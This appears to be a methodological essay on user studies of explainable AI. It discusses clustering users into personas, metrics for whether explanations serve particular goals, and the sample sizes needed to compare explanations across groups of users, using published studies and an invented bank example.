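*Understanding User Preferences for Interaction Styles in Conversational Recommender System* (Mahmud, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2025) reports more checks than the persona studies. Participants read two scripted conversations in which a system helped someone shop for clothes. One was short and direct, and the other was exploratory, with more questions and suggestions. Participants chose the one they preferred and rated the importance of eight qualities, including accuracy, novelty and clear explanations.

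The researchers analysed the 139 people who had a definite preference. They used *hierarchical clustering*, which starts with everyone in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. They compared solutions with three to nine groups and chose five. The average adjusted Rand index across resamples was 0.77, so the groups were fairly stable.

| Group | People | Highest average rating (out of 5) | Lowest average rating | Preferred the exploratory conversation |
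|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | Attentiveness and response quality, 4.91 | Novelty, 4.41 | 68% |
| 2 | 18 | Response quality, 3.33 | Adaptability, 2.89 | 50% |
| 3 | 24 | Adaptability, 4.29 | Novelty, 2.71 | 29% |
| 4 | 26 | Accuracy, 4.81 | Novelty, 3.54 | 31% |
| 5 | 37 | Adaptability, 4.32 | Explanation, 3.51 | 30% |

The groups differed significantly in which conversation they preferred (the counts give p = 0.005, though the paper's summary of its hypotheses lists p = 0.033). Mahmud and colleagues conclude that a system could choose a conversation style for people based on their stated priorities.

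The table instead suggests that most of the difference in preference is between people who rated everything as important and everyone else. Groups 1 and 2 differ mainly in how high their ratings are overall. In both groups, the average rating for each of the eight qualities is within about a third of a point of the group's overall average, so neither group has marked priorities. Groups 3, 4 and 5 do have different priorities, yet they chose the exploratory conversation almost equally often. Participants also rated the qualities after reading the conversations, so enthusiasm for the exploratory one may have raised their ratings.

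The average silhouette score was 0.146, far below 0.5, although Mahmud and colleagues take it as further support for the groups. Scores tend to be low when a program clusters many items without condensing them first, so a low score doesn't prove that there are no groups. But a low score combined with high stability is consistent with a program repeatedly dividing a continuous range of opinions in much the same places.

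### A search that found nothing

Nashed, Goldman and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, looked for groups without success. They showed 189 people from the United States and Canada three clips of a simulated car changing lanes or speed. After each manoeuvre, participants ranked seven explanations of it, which differed in the method used to produce them and the kind of reason they gave. Some, for example, referred to current traffic and others to the rewards built into the car's planning.

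The rankings were similar across genders, age groups and levels of driving experience. The researchers then looked for more complex links between personal characteristics and preferences, using several clustering methods that they don't name, and found nothing significant. They suggest that designers should therefore be confident that the overall ranking will hold in many settings.

The consistent rankings are stronger evidence for that conclusion than the failure to find clusters, because cluster analysis easily misses overlapping groups. The result fits the evidence that most personal traits predict little about which explanations people need. It doesn't show whether the participants would have grouped by goal, since the researchers neither assigned goals nor asked about them.

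Nashed and colleagues still help readers by mentioning the search. If researchers report only the searches that succeed, readers can't tell how often the method finds groups by chance.

### How far apart the groups have to be

Whether cluster analysis finds groups depends mostly on their *separation*, the distance between their centres measured in standard deviations. If two groups' averages differ by δᵢ standard deviations on item i, then over n items the separation is

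Δ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

Differences on single items therefore add up slowly. If two groups differ by 0.8 standard deviations on each of six items, which psychologists would call a large difference, the separation Δ is √(6 × 0.64), or about 2. A separation of 4 would take 25 such items, or six items on which the groups differ by 1.6 standard deviations each.

Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2020), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, used simulations to find out what separation is enough. They generated artificial data with known groups, 100 times for each combination of group number, sample size and separation, and counted how often k-means gave a silhouette score of at least 0.5. This share is the method's *power*, the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. With four groups of equal size, the results were:

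| People in total | Power at Δ = 3 | Power at Δ = 4 | Power at Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 52% | 85% |
| 20 | 30% | 67% | 99% |
| 40 | 9% | 72% | 100% |
| 80 | 6% | 75% | 100% |
| 160 | 0% | 78% | 100% |

At a separation of 3, power falls as the number of participants grows, unlike in most kinds of study. A small sample may by chance have a gap between the groups that lifts the score above 0.5, whereas in a large sample the score settles at its true value, which is below 0.5 for overlapping groups. The 40% in the top row is therefore largely due to chance and is not a reason to run small studies.

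Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 people per group, but only if researchers expect a separation of about 4. Even then, four groups of 20 fall slightly short of the usual target of 80% power. If the groups are unequal, the smallest one needs 20 to 30 people. Finding a group whose goal is shared by one person in ten therefore requires a sample of 200 to 300.

Other methods do better when groups are moderately separated. *C-means* resembles k-means but gives each person a degree of membership in every group, so somebody halfway between two centres counts partly towards both. At a separation of 3, it detected four groups of ten people 75% of the time, compared with 9% for k-means. Mixture models, which include latent class analysis, performed about as well as c-means on numerical ratings. Neither method reported groups in simulated samples of 120 people that had none.

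Yes-or-no answers contain less information. In a later guide, Dalmaijer simulated two equal-sized groups with differences like those reported in psychology journals, which average 0.68 standard deviations. K-means needed about 30 people per group and 36 items. Latent class analysis needed about 150 per group with 20 items, or 100 with 36. Dalmaijer considers smaller differences more realistic because journals favour large effects. When the differences were smaller, latent class analysis didn't reliably find the groups even with thousands of people.

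### What 40 farmers can support

The 40 dairy farmers were split into five groups, with an average of eight farmers per group and five in the smallest. The closest case that Dalmaijer and colleagues simulated is four groups of ten, where k-means had 9% power at a separation of 3 and 72% at 4. If the farmers' groups differed by 0.68 standard deviations on each of the six items, the separation would be 1.7, and k-means would almost never detect the groups.

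Some personas could be much further apart. Farmers who want full information about their data and farmers who want almost none might differ by two standard deviations on all three privacy items, which alone would give a separation of 3.5. But the power to tell all the groups apart depends on the two closest ones, and the Pragmatist is between several others. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that some farmers want much more detail than others, especially about privacy, but weak evidence that there are five kinds of farmer.

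Girmay and colleagues would have needed 160 to 240 farmers for the smallest persona to have 20 to 30 members, at its observed share of 12.5%. Two older rules of thumb would also have required more than 40 farmers. With six items, the rule of 70 people per item gives 420, and the rule of 2ⁿ people for n items gives 64. Dalmaijer's simulations contradict the assumption behind both rules that more items require more people, since extra items can reduce the number needed if the groups differ on them.

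The 139 users of conversational recommenders come closer to the recommended group size, with an average of 28 per group and 18 in the smallest. Poor separation between these groups is more likely to be a problem than the number of users. The 70 software users were divided among four personas, with an average of fewer than 18 per persona.

A bank that already has a good list of goals would therefore do better to ask people for their main goal. This takes one question instead of dozens, and it works even if the groups aren't far apart. Cluster analysis is more useful earlier, when the bank suspects that its list is incomplete or wants to know which goals tend to go together. For example, the answers might show that people who want to contest a decision nearly always want to find faults in the system too, so one group could cover both.

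### Why the same answers can't confirm the groups

Groups found by cluster analysis will nearly always differ significantly on the items used to form them, even if no real groups exist. Researchers are often tempted to test for these differences, but finding them is not evidence that the groups are real.

Suppose 40 people rate one goal, and their ratings form a single bell curve. K-means with two groups cuts the curve near the middle. The means of the two halves are then about 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the standard deviation within each half is about 0.6 times that of the whole curve. The *effect size* d, which here is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups, is about 2.6, more than three times what psychologists call large. An ordinary significance test would give a probability far below one in a million for such a difference,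 because the test assumes that the groups were formed without looking at the ratings.

Saying that the privacy-skeptics among the farmers want more privacy detail than the minimalists is circular in this way, because the farmers' wishes about privacy were used to form those groups. Comparing the groups' ages would not be circular, because age wasn't used in the clustering. Mahmud and colleagues also compared their groups on something they hadn't used to form them, a choice between conversations, so their significant result isn't an artefact of this kind.

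Some circularity can remain even then. Researchers may try several methods and several values of k, and keep the grouping that gives the clearest difference in the outcome. A second sample removes this problem, provided that they fix everything beforehand. At the bank, the procedure would be:

1. Cluster the first sample, and write down the number of groups, their centres and the way the ratings were scaled.
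2. Cluster a second sample from scratch, and check whether groups with similar centres appear.
3. Put each person in the second sample into the group with the nearest centre from the first.
4. Compare these groups on something that the clustering didn't use, such as how many wrong recommendations people catch with each type of explanation.

The last step is essential because, if the bank compared the new people on the same ratings it had just used to group them, it would split a second bell curve at the same point and find the same d of 2.6.

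Few persona studies have gone this far. Puglisi had respondents try software to see whether they behaved as their personas would, but the personas came from those respondents' own survey. *Modeling and Evaluating Personas with Software Explainability Requirements* (2021) describes a study that built personas from 61 people's answers and later asked 60 people with the same characteristics to each judge the persona they identified with most. If people agree with a persona they chose themselves, that shows they can find a description that suits them, but not that the groups differ in what they need.

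If recruiting twice is impractical, the bank can randomly split one large sample in half instead. Each half must be large enough to cluster on its own. For five groups of equal size, with 20 to 30 people per group in each half, that means 200 to 300 participants in total.

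## Measuring whether an explanation serves a given goal

Once researchers know what each group of participants wants from an explanation, they need a test of whether people got it. Kenny and colleagues propose one pattern for all such tests, which they intend for language models standing in for participants as well as for people:

M_p(ξ) = E[φ(X⁺)], where X⁺ = Interaction(X | ξ).

Here p is the purpose and ξ is the explanation. X is what the study evaluates, which can be the person (H), the system (AI) or the two working together. The plus sign marks the state of X after someone has worked with the explanation. The function φ turns that state into a score, such as accuracy, where higher is better. E is the average over person-system pairs drawn from ρ, the population the researchers want to describe. The bar means "given", because the result depends on which explanation people saw.

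The pattern has five versions:

- Improving the model: E[φ(AI⁺)], where AI⁺ = Improve(AI | H, ξ). A person uses the explanation to change the system, and researchers score the changed system.
- Learning from the model: E[φ(H⁺)], where H⁺ = Teach(H | AI, ξ). Researchers score what the person can do afterwards without help.
- Calibrating reliance: E[φ(HAI⁺)], where HAI⁺ = Adapt(HAI | ξ). HAI is the person and the system as a team in which the person has the final say, and researchers score the team's decisions.
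- Acting on a recommendation: E[Follows(H | ξ) × Benefit(H, AI | ξ)]. Follows is 1 if the person takes the recommended action and 0 if not. Benefit is what the action is worth.
- Engagement: E[Engagement(H, AI | ξ)]. Researchers record, for example, how long people use the system or how often they take up its suggestions.

At the hypothetical bank, the engineer's goal fits the first version, the loan officer's the third and the rejected applicant's the fourth. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more than five purposes, and the bank would need at least one more, for applicants who want to contest a decision. To measure this in the same way, researchers could show the explanation to applicants whose files contain an error and count how many find it. They would also need files without errors, because someone who disputes every entry would find every error even if the explanation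 didn't help.

The fourth version multiplies adoption by benefit for each person and then averages the products, which can give a different result from multiplying the two averages. Suppose one applicant follows the advice and gains 1,000, while another ignores advice that would have gained her 5,000. The average of the two products is 500. Multiplying average adoption (one half) by average benefit (3,000) would give 1,500, three times the correct figure. A study that measures adoption in one sample and benefit in another can't detect this error.

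Researchers also have to define the benefit. Kenny and colleagues allow it to include the interest the bank earns, so an explanation could score well if it led applicants to take larger loans. The formula also omits costs, such as the 10,000 that the applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment would repay unnecessarily.

Engagement has a similar problem, because the company that runs a system often wants it more than the user does. Kenny and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment in which Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl asked people how likely they were to see a recommended film, given various explanations. Across the six explanations that Kenny and colleagues reuse, the average answer ranged from 3.94 to 5.25 out of 7. A persuasive explanation would raise this score even if the film were bad.

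### Health workers improving a diabetes model

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version with 70 people who had experience of caring for diabetes patients, including nurses, paramedics and trainees. They were asked to improve a model that predicts diabetes and was correct for about 80% of test cases. Its training data, the records of 768 patients, had known faults such as an implausible number of zeros. Participants had 15 minutes to change the data by dropping features, excluding patients or accepting automatic corrections. The program then retrained the model and displayed its new accuracy.

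Each participant used one of three dashboards, assigned at random. The data-centric dashboard showed the distribution of the training data and the problems in them. The model-centric dashboard showed the most important features and a set of decision rules. The hybrid dashboard combined the two. In the formula, H is the health worker, AI is the diabetes model, ξ is the dashboard and φ is the accuracy after retraining.

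The hybrid group ended with significantly more accurate models than either of the other groups, and 89% of its 18 members improved on the original. The paper's figures for the other two groups are inconsistent. It reports that 59.25% of the data-centric group and 40% of the model-centric group improved the model, but 59.25% of the 25 people in the data-centric group would be 14.8 people. The percentages fit if the two group sizes are swapped, with 16 of 27 improving the model in the data-centric group and 10 of 25 in the model-centric group. The accuracy of these two groups' models didn't differ significantly (p = 0.102).

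The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the system, how well they thought they understood it, or how well they answered questions about it. But the hybrid group reported a heavier workload, so a researcher who had measured only trust, understanding and workload would have judged the hybrid the worst of the three.

No group worked without an explanation, so the study can rank the dashboards but can't show that any of them is better than no explanation. Participants could also try many changes and keep the one that scored highest on the test cases, so part of the improvement may be due to chance.

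Bhattacharya and colleagues interviewed another 30 people about the dashboards, and 16 thought model-centric information was not enough by itself. One wanted to know which risk factors to target to lower a patient's risk. Like the rejected applicant, this person wanted to know what to change to get a better outcome, and the accuracy of a retrained model doesn't measure whether an explanation helps with that.

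### Learning to predict who is over the alcohol limit

For the second version, Kenny and colleagues use an experiment from Warren, Keane and Byrne's *Features of Explainability* (2022). Its 127 online participants learned to predict whether an app would classify someone as over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app relied on five facts: units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full.

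Participants first made 40 predictions and saw the correct answer after each one. The counterfactual group also read, for example, that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. The causal group read that he was over the limit because he drank four units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then made 40 more predictions without feedback or explanations.

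| Group | Participants | Accuracy | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group (p = 0.003), but no other difference in accuracy between the groups was significant. A separate trend test supported the order of counterfactual, causal, then control, though the causal group's middle position is much less certain than the counterfactual group's lead over the control. The causal explanation would have ranked last if judged by ratings of satisfaction and trust.

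The lead is modest in practical terms, since half the people described were over the limit and guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Warren and colleagues report an effect size d of 0.22, but their means and standard deviations imply one of nearly 0.6. The accuracies also cover both phases, whereas the formula for learning includes only performance after the explanations are removed. The benefit of the explanations didn't differ significantly between the phases, so it probably lasted.

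Whichever explanation they had, participants became more accurate from the first phase to the second for gender and stomach, which have two possible values each, but not for units, weight or time. Most of the facts in a loan application are amounts, as units, weight and time are.

Both experiments sampled people but used a single model, so they can't show how much the results depend on the model.

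### Relying on advice and acting on it

*Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The formula for reliance scores the accuracy of the final decisions, which can be the same for users who rely on the system very differently. Suppose the bank's system is right about 80 of 100 applications. A loan officer who always follows it decides 80 correctly. Another officer, who follows 70 of the 80 right recommendations and overrides 10 of the 20 wrong ones, also decides 80 correctly but, unlike the first, could catch an error such as a false missed payment.

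Researchers should therefore report how often people follow right recommendations (100% and 87.5% here) separately from how often they override wrong ones (0% and 50%). They should also report how often the system was wrong in the study. If half its recommendations had been wrong, the first officer would have been right 50% of the time and the second 69%, even with no change in their behaviour.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared two forms of explanation on two prediction tasks. Feature attributions didn't improve people's decisions and led people to follow the AI more often when it was wrong. Similar examples led to better decisions than attributions. With them, people and the AI together also did better than either did alone. This is some evidence for showing loan officers similar past customers,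 as the IBM toolkit does.

*Recourse* is the set of steps an affected person can take to change a decision. Kenny and colleagues describe a study by Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima in which Japanese participants imagined that a lender had rejected their loan application, then rated their willingness to carry out each of five plans for getting approval. Willingness was moderately related to an objective metric, the size of the change a plan required, and people were less willing to make larger changes. But the study covers only half of the formula because it didn't measure benefit, and people who say they would repay a debt may not do so.

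### What experts and crowd workers consider important

Asking people which qualities matter for each goal and then measuring those qualities takes less work than running a separate test for every goal. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected 12 evaluation criteria from the literature and asked two groups to rate their importance in different situations, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

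The first survey had 35 experts on explainable AI, nearly all of them researchers. Each considered one of five applications: investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between applications, so the second survey used only investment. It had 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets and had practised applying the definitions.

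| Criterion | The explanation… | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | is true to how the AI reaches its recommendations | 4.30 | 4.38 |
| Translucence | is open about its own limitations | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Uncertainty | shows how sure the AI is | 4.15 | 4.26 |
| Stability | stays consistent for similar cases | 4.01 | 4.15 |
| Interactivity | can answer follow-up questions | 3.92 | 3.91 |
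| Comprehensibility | is easy to understand | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| Completeness | covers everything the AI uses, or applies to many cases | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Actionability | helps the person decide what to do next | 3.55 | 3.89 |
| Compactness | gives only necessary information | 3.45 | 2.98 |
| Coherence | fits what the person already knows | 3.23 | 3.71 |
| Personalisation | suits the person's needs and preferences | 3.14 | 3.88 |
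| Novelty | tells the person something new | 2.82 | 3.04 |

These averages cover six usage contexts for the experts and five for the crowd workers, whom the researchers didn't ask about improving a model. A usage context here is similar to an explanation goal. The next table gives the combined ratings of both groups, except in its first row.

| Usage context | Highest-rated criteria, in order | More important than in other contexts | Less important |
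|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the model (experts only) | Faithfulness, stability, uncertainty | Stability | Interactivity |
| Assess what the AI can do | Comprehensibility, uncertainty, translucence | Comprehensibility, uncertainty, personalisation | Faithfulness, interactivity, completeness |
| Make a decision with the AI's help | Uncertainty, translucence, faithfulness | Uncertainty, comprehensibility, actionability | Stability, completeness |
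| Adjust how the AI works for oneself | Translucence, uncertainty, faithfulness | Interactivity (experts), personalisation (crowd workers) | Comprehensibility |
| Learn about the subject | Stability, faithfulness, comprehensibility | Stability, comprehensibility, completeness | Uncertainty |
| Audit the model | Faithfulness, translucence, completeness | Completeness | Comprehensibility |

Context affected some criteria much more than others. The combined rating for completeness ranged from 3.34 for making a decision to 4.28 for auditing, while faithfulness never fell below 4.1. Among the experts, the evidence that priorities depended on context was modest (p = 0.038).

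Experts and crowd workers disagreed most clearly about interactivity and personalisation. For making a decision, experts rated interactivity highest of all 12 criteria, at 4.29, while crowd workers put it seventh, at 3.81. For adjusting the AI, crowd workers rated personalisation 4.09 and experts rated it 2.94. Liao and colleagues suggest that experts imagined users asking questions until they found what they needed, whereas users would rather have the system provide it without being asked.

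Crowd workers also rated compactness lowest overall, although size is one of the most common objective metrics. They did want explanations to be easy to understand, which suggests they value brevity only when it helps them understand. Experts considered compactness fairly important for assessing what an AI can do (4.00), but crowd workers didn't (3.12).

None of the six contexts is the rejected applicant's. This may be one reason why actionability ended up in the middle of the list.

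Liao and colleagues propose using such ratings as weights. Researchers would score an explanation method on every criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's importance in a given context, and add the results. A low total would be a reason not to use the method in that context. But the ratings are too close together to work well as weights. For assessing what an AI can do, novelty was rated lowest at 2.75 and the top criterion was rated 4.24, so novelty would still count about two-thirds as much as the top criterion. Even a criterion that everyone rated unimportant would have a weight of 1 instead of 0.

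### What people say matters and what helps them

Liao and colleagues warn that opinions may not reflect how much each criterion affects people's behaviour, so the ratings are most useful for suggesting what to test. For example, both groups want an explanation to convey uncertainty, and Liao and colleagues propose checking whether people can use it to tell which predictions are uncertain. The test task still has to resemble the user's goal. They cite work by Buçinca and colleagues which found that forward simulation is a poor guide to success on real tasks.

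In *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) come closer to comparing goals directly. They asked 89 people to imagine being each of three patients whose risk of heart disease an AI had predicted. The goal was to understand the prediction for the first patient, change it for the second and keep it for the third. After a basic explanation, participants chose at least three of six follow-up questions and rated the answers.

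Participants' choices varied with the goal, but their ratings of usefulness differed significantly between explanations only when they wanted to change the prediction. For that goal, an explanation of which changes would lead to a different prediction scored 6.27 out of 7, compared with 5.12 for the basic explanation. Perhaps all the explanations served the other two goals equally well, or perhaps the ratings weren't sensitive enough to detect a difference. Each goal also came with a different patient, whose circumstances could have influenced the results.

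Another approach is to ask people what they would do with an explanation. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with an AI's help, and the teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses. Participants thought aloud while looking at a mock-up of the system. The researchers identified 12 categories of information the participants wanted and 60 actions they would take in response.

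They counted about 200 mentions of actions within the system, such as opening a patient's record, and 270 of actions outside it, such as calling a pharmacist. Another 2,190 were "mental state actions", such as comparing the output with what one already knows or trusting the system more. Feature attributions don't contain the most frequently mentioned category of information, which was material from outside sources, such as medical guidelines, for checking the AI's output.

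Mansi and colleagues suggest that developers write down which action each piece of information should lead to and then check whether users take it. This is a good way to find out that an explanation has no effect, but it can't show that an effect is good. This is especially true if greater trust counts as an action, because people can come to trust a system that is wrong. No one in the study chose a real dose or placed a real student. To show that an explanation helped, researchers would have to check whether doses and placements improved.

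### Three goals with three different winners

Suppose the bank tests three explanations, and a condition with none, on people with each goal. Engineers search for planted faults, and loan officers decide on applications. Rejected applicants propose a change, which counts as a success if the real model would then approve them and they say they would make it. All the results are invented:

| Explanation | Engineers: faults found | Loan officers: correct decisions | Applicants: successful plans | Average | Rules or lines |
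|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 66% | 20% | 41% | 0 |
| Rule set | 70% | 64% | 31% | 55% | 9 |
| Feature attribution | 55% | 76% | 34% | 55% | 4 |
| Counterfactual | 40% | 61% | 64% | 55% | 1 |

The rule set is best for engineers, the attribution for loan officers and the counterfactual for applicants. But all three have the same average, so researchers who reported only the average would conclude that the choice makes no difference. They would also miss that loan officers do worse with the rule set or the counterfactual than with no explanation.

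The average also depends on whom the researchers recruit. With 60 applicants, 20 engineers and 20 loan officers, the counterfactual has the highest average at 59%, compared with 47% for the attribution and 45% for the rule set. With 60 engineers, 20 applicants and 20 loan officers, the rule set has the highest average at 61%.

A rule count would be no better. Strictly, it can't score the attribution, which has no rules. If each line of the attribution counts as one rule, showing no explanation gets the lowest count, followed by the counterfactual, which is the right choice for applicants but the worst for the other two groups.

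### When one explanation has to serve everyone

The bank can often give each group its own explanation instead of choosing one for everyone. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, give the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. They argue that one explanation isn't enough for all three. But the bank may have to use a single explanation if, for example, loan officers and applicants need to discuss the same page.

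It could then calculate a weighted total,

total(ξ) = Σ w_p × s_p(ξ),

where s_p is the explanation's score for purpose p, w_p is the importance of that purpose, and the weights add up to 1. The scores first need a common scale, because finding one more fault in every hundred isn't obviously worth the same as making one more correct decision in every hundred. One option is to set no explanation at 0 and the best explanation for each goal at 1:

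| Explanation | Engineers | Loan officers | Applicants | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Feature attribution | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Counterfactual | 0.09 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The attribution now scores highest by a wide margin, although the three were tied before. The best explanation improves loan officers' results by 10 percentage points and applicants' by 44, so on the new scale each point for a loan officer counts 4.4 times as much as a point for an applicant. The choice of scale therefore affects how much weight each group gets. If the bank gives applicants more than about 59% of the weight and splits the rest equally between the other two groups, the counterfactual scores highest.

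More data would make the scores more precise but wouldn't determine the weights. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a year and rejects 5,000. Replacing the attribution with the counterfactual would give 1,500 more rejected applicants a successful plan, but loan officers would make 1,500 more wrong decisions. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad it is to be wrongly refused a loan, or to get one you can't repay, compared with not knowing how to qualify. The bank, its customers and a regulator could reasonably disagree. Liao and colleagues similarly call the field's choice of evaluation criteria "value-laden", because what researchers measure influences which methods they develop.

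The bank should therefore set its weights before it sees the results, say who chose them, and publish the score for each goal so that others can apply their own weights. It could also rule out any explanation that leaves a group worse off than no explanation, in which case only the attribution would pass here. But this rule is a value judgement too, since it puts loan officers' decisions ahead of the 1,500 applicants who would have benefited from the counterfactual.

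Finally, the bank could put the attribution and the counterfactual on the same page. The hybrid dashboard in the diabetes study suggests combining explanations can work, but its users also reported a heavier workload, and a loan officer has less than 15 minutes for each file. The bank would have to test the combined page as a fourth explanation instead of assuming it keeps the advantages of both.

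## How many participants a comparison between goal groups needs

In the invented results for the bank, loan officers' rate of correct decisions was ten percentage points higher with the feature attribution than with no explanation. If only a dozen officers had taken part, a gap that large could easily have been due to chance.

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022 and found that 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size. They accepted almost any reason, including a small budget or the size of earlier studies. Of the 126 studies that used only quantitative methods, 15 reported a power analysis, which calculates the sample size needed to detect an effect of a given size.

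An appendix repeats the review without the 14 papers that lacked peer review, and gives the share of papers without a reason as 82.5%. That figure must be an error, because it implies that 36 papers gave a reason, when only 26 did in the full set. Other counts in the same appendix put the share at 87.9%.

Peters and Carman also found that 68.2% of the papers generalised without restriction, for example to "users" or "people". This figure is easier to dispute because one such sentence was enough to count a paper, and the tense of a verb could decide whether a sentence qualified. They suggest, for example, changing "users prefer" to "users preferred". A more serious problem for anyone interested in goal groups is that 107 of the 152 studies of lay users contained no indication that the researchers had asked about technical background. Without that information, the researchers couldn't have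 compared people with and without AI knowledge afterwards, however many they had tested.

A larger review, *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025), analysed 607 papers with user studies. Adding participants would not fix the problems it found. Most of the studies lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, and they poorly reflected real users and applications.

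Researchers can't safely copy the usual sample size either. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites Caine's 2016 review of user studies at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The median study had 20 participants, and three quarters had 46 or fewer. If researchers divide 20 people between two explanations, they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, well above the 0.8 that psychologists call large. Samples of this size may be enough for the many CHI studies that are interviews or show everyone both versions, but they would be too small for the bank.

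### Two explanations, one group

The simplest case compares two explanations among people who share a goal. If n people see each explanation and their scores are measured in standard deviations, the difference between the two averages varies by chance from study to study, with a standard error of √(2/n).

A two-sided test with a 5% error rate calls a difference significant if it is more than z₁ = 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true difference d has to lie another z₂ = 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, so that only one study in five falls short of it. This gives

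d = (z₁ + z₂) × √(2/n)

and therefore

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

| Difference to detect (d) | People per explanation, by the formula | With a t-test | Total with a t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 394 | 788 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 64 | 128 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 26 | 52 |

The t-test requires slightly more participants because it estimates the standard deviation from the data. Halving d quadruples the required sample, so the choice of d matters far more than this correction.

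If loan officers' accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, d = 0.5 means an improvement of 5 points. The bank should plan its study around the improvement that would justify introducing the explanation. A small pilot study rarely gives a useful estimate of d. With ten people per explanation, an observed d of 0.5 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 1.4.

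Some published calculations match the formula. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) planned for d = 0.35 and reports 130 people per condition. The formula gives 129, and basing the calculation on the t-test adds one person per condition.

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked 42 computer science students to edit handwritten digits that a neural network had misread, so that it would read them correctly. Half the students were told to make the smallest possible changes. The researchers report that 21 people per group gave 80% power for d = 0.8 at a 5% error rate, but the table requires 26. Their number fits a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction and lowers z₁ to 1.64. With a two-sided test, 21 per group gives about 72% power. The study still found a difference, as the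 students told to make small changes made clearly smaller ones (p < 0.001).

With more than two explanations, researchers often use *Cohen's f*, the standard deviation of the condition averages divided by the standard deviation within conditions. For two equal groups, f is half of d. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) used f = 0.25 in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, a study of software that recommends where police should patrol. They correctly calculated that four conditions (text, pictures, both, or no explanation) needed about 179 people in total, and analysed 180. But that calculation is for an overall test of whether the four conditions differ at all. With 45 people in each condition, the power to detect a difference of d = 0.5 between two particular conditions is only about 65%.

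### Testing each goal group separately

The bank has three goal groups and could run the same comparison in each. If neither explanation is better for anyone, the probability that at least one of the three tests finds a significant difference is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The *Bonferroni correction* lowers this probability by dividing the error rate by the number of tests. Each test then uses an error rate of 1.67% instead of 5%, which raises z₁ to 2.39. For d = 0.5, the formula gives 84 people per explanation in each group, or 504 altogether.

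That number gives each group an 80% chance of a significant result, but the chance that all three groups show one is only 0.8³, or 51%. A bank that wants an 80% chance of detecting the benefit in every group needs 120 people per explanation in each group, or 720 in total. With the smaller number, the study could miss the benefit in one group by chance, and the bank could wrongly conclude that the explanation works for engineers and applicants but not for loan officers.

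### Showing that one group benefits more

Separate tests can show that an explanation helps engineers and that it helps applicants. They don't show that it helps engineers more. That claim is an interaction, and it concerns a difference between two differences:

D = (engineers' gain from the explanation) − (applicants' gain from the explanation).

Four averages now contribute random error instead of two. According to *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, the variance of such an estimate is the sum of the four cells' variances, each divided by the number of people in that cell. With n people in every cell and scores in standard deviations, the standard error is therefore √(4/n), and

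n = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / D² ≈ 31.4 / D².

For D = 0.5, this gives 126 people in each of the four cells, or 504 in all. Three separate tests happen to need the same total, but they address a different question. For medical trials, *Subgroup analysis in multi level hierarchical cluster randomized trials* (2024) also gives separate formulas for the difference between subgroups and the effect within each.

A difference of 0.5 is also optimistic. It would arise if the explanation improved engineers' results by half a standard deviation and did nothing for applicants. If applicants gained half as much as engineers, D would be 0.25, and the study would need about 2,010 people.

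Simonsohn argued in a 2014 post on the blog Data Colada that if an effect disappears completely in a second group, researchers need twice as many people per cell to show the interaction as they needed to show the original effect. If the effect shrinks by 70%, they need four times as many per cell. The number of cells also doubles from two to four, so in that case a study of 100 people becomes one of 800. *The 'No-Way' Interactions*, a chapter of an online guide to power analysis, checks this by simulation. With two cells of 50 people, 69% of simulated studies detected an effect of d = 0.5. Studies needed four cells of 200 to have about the same power to detect that the effect was 70% smaller in another group.

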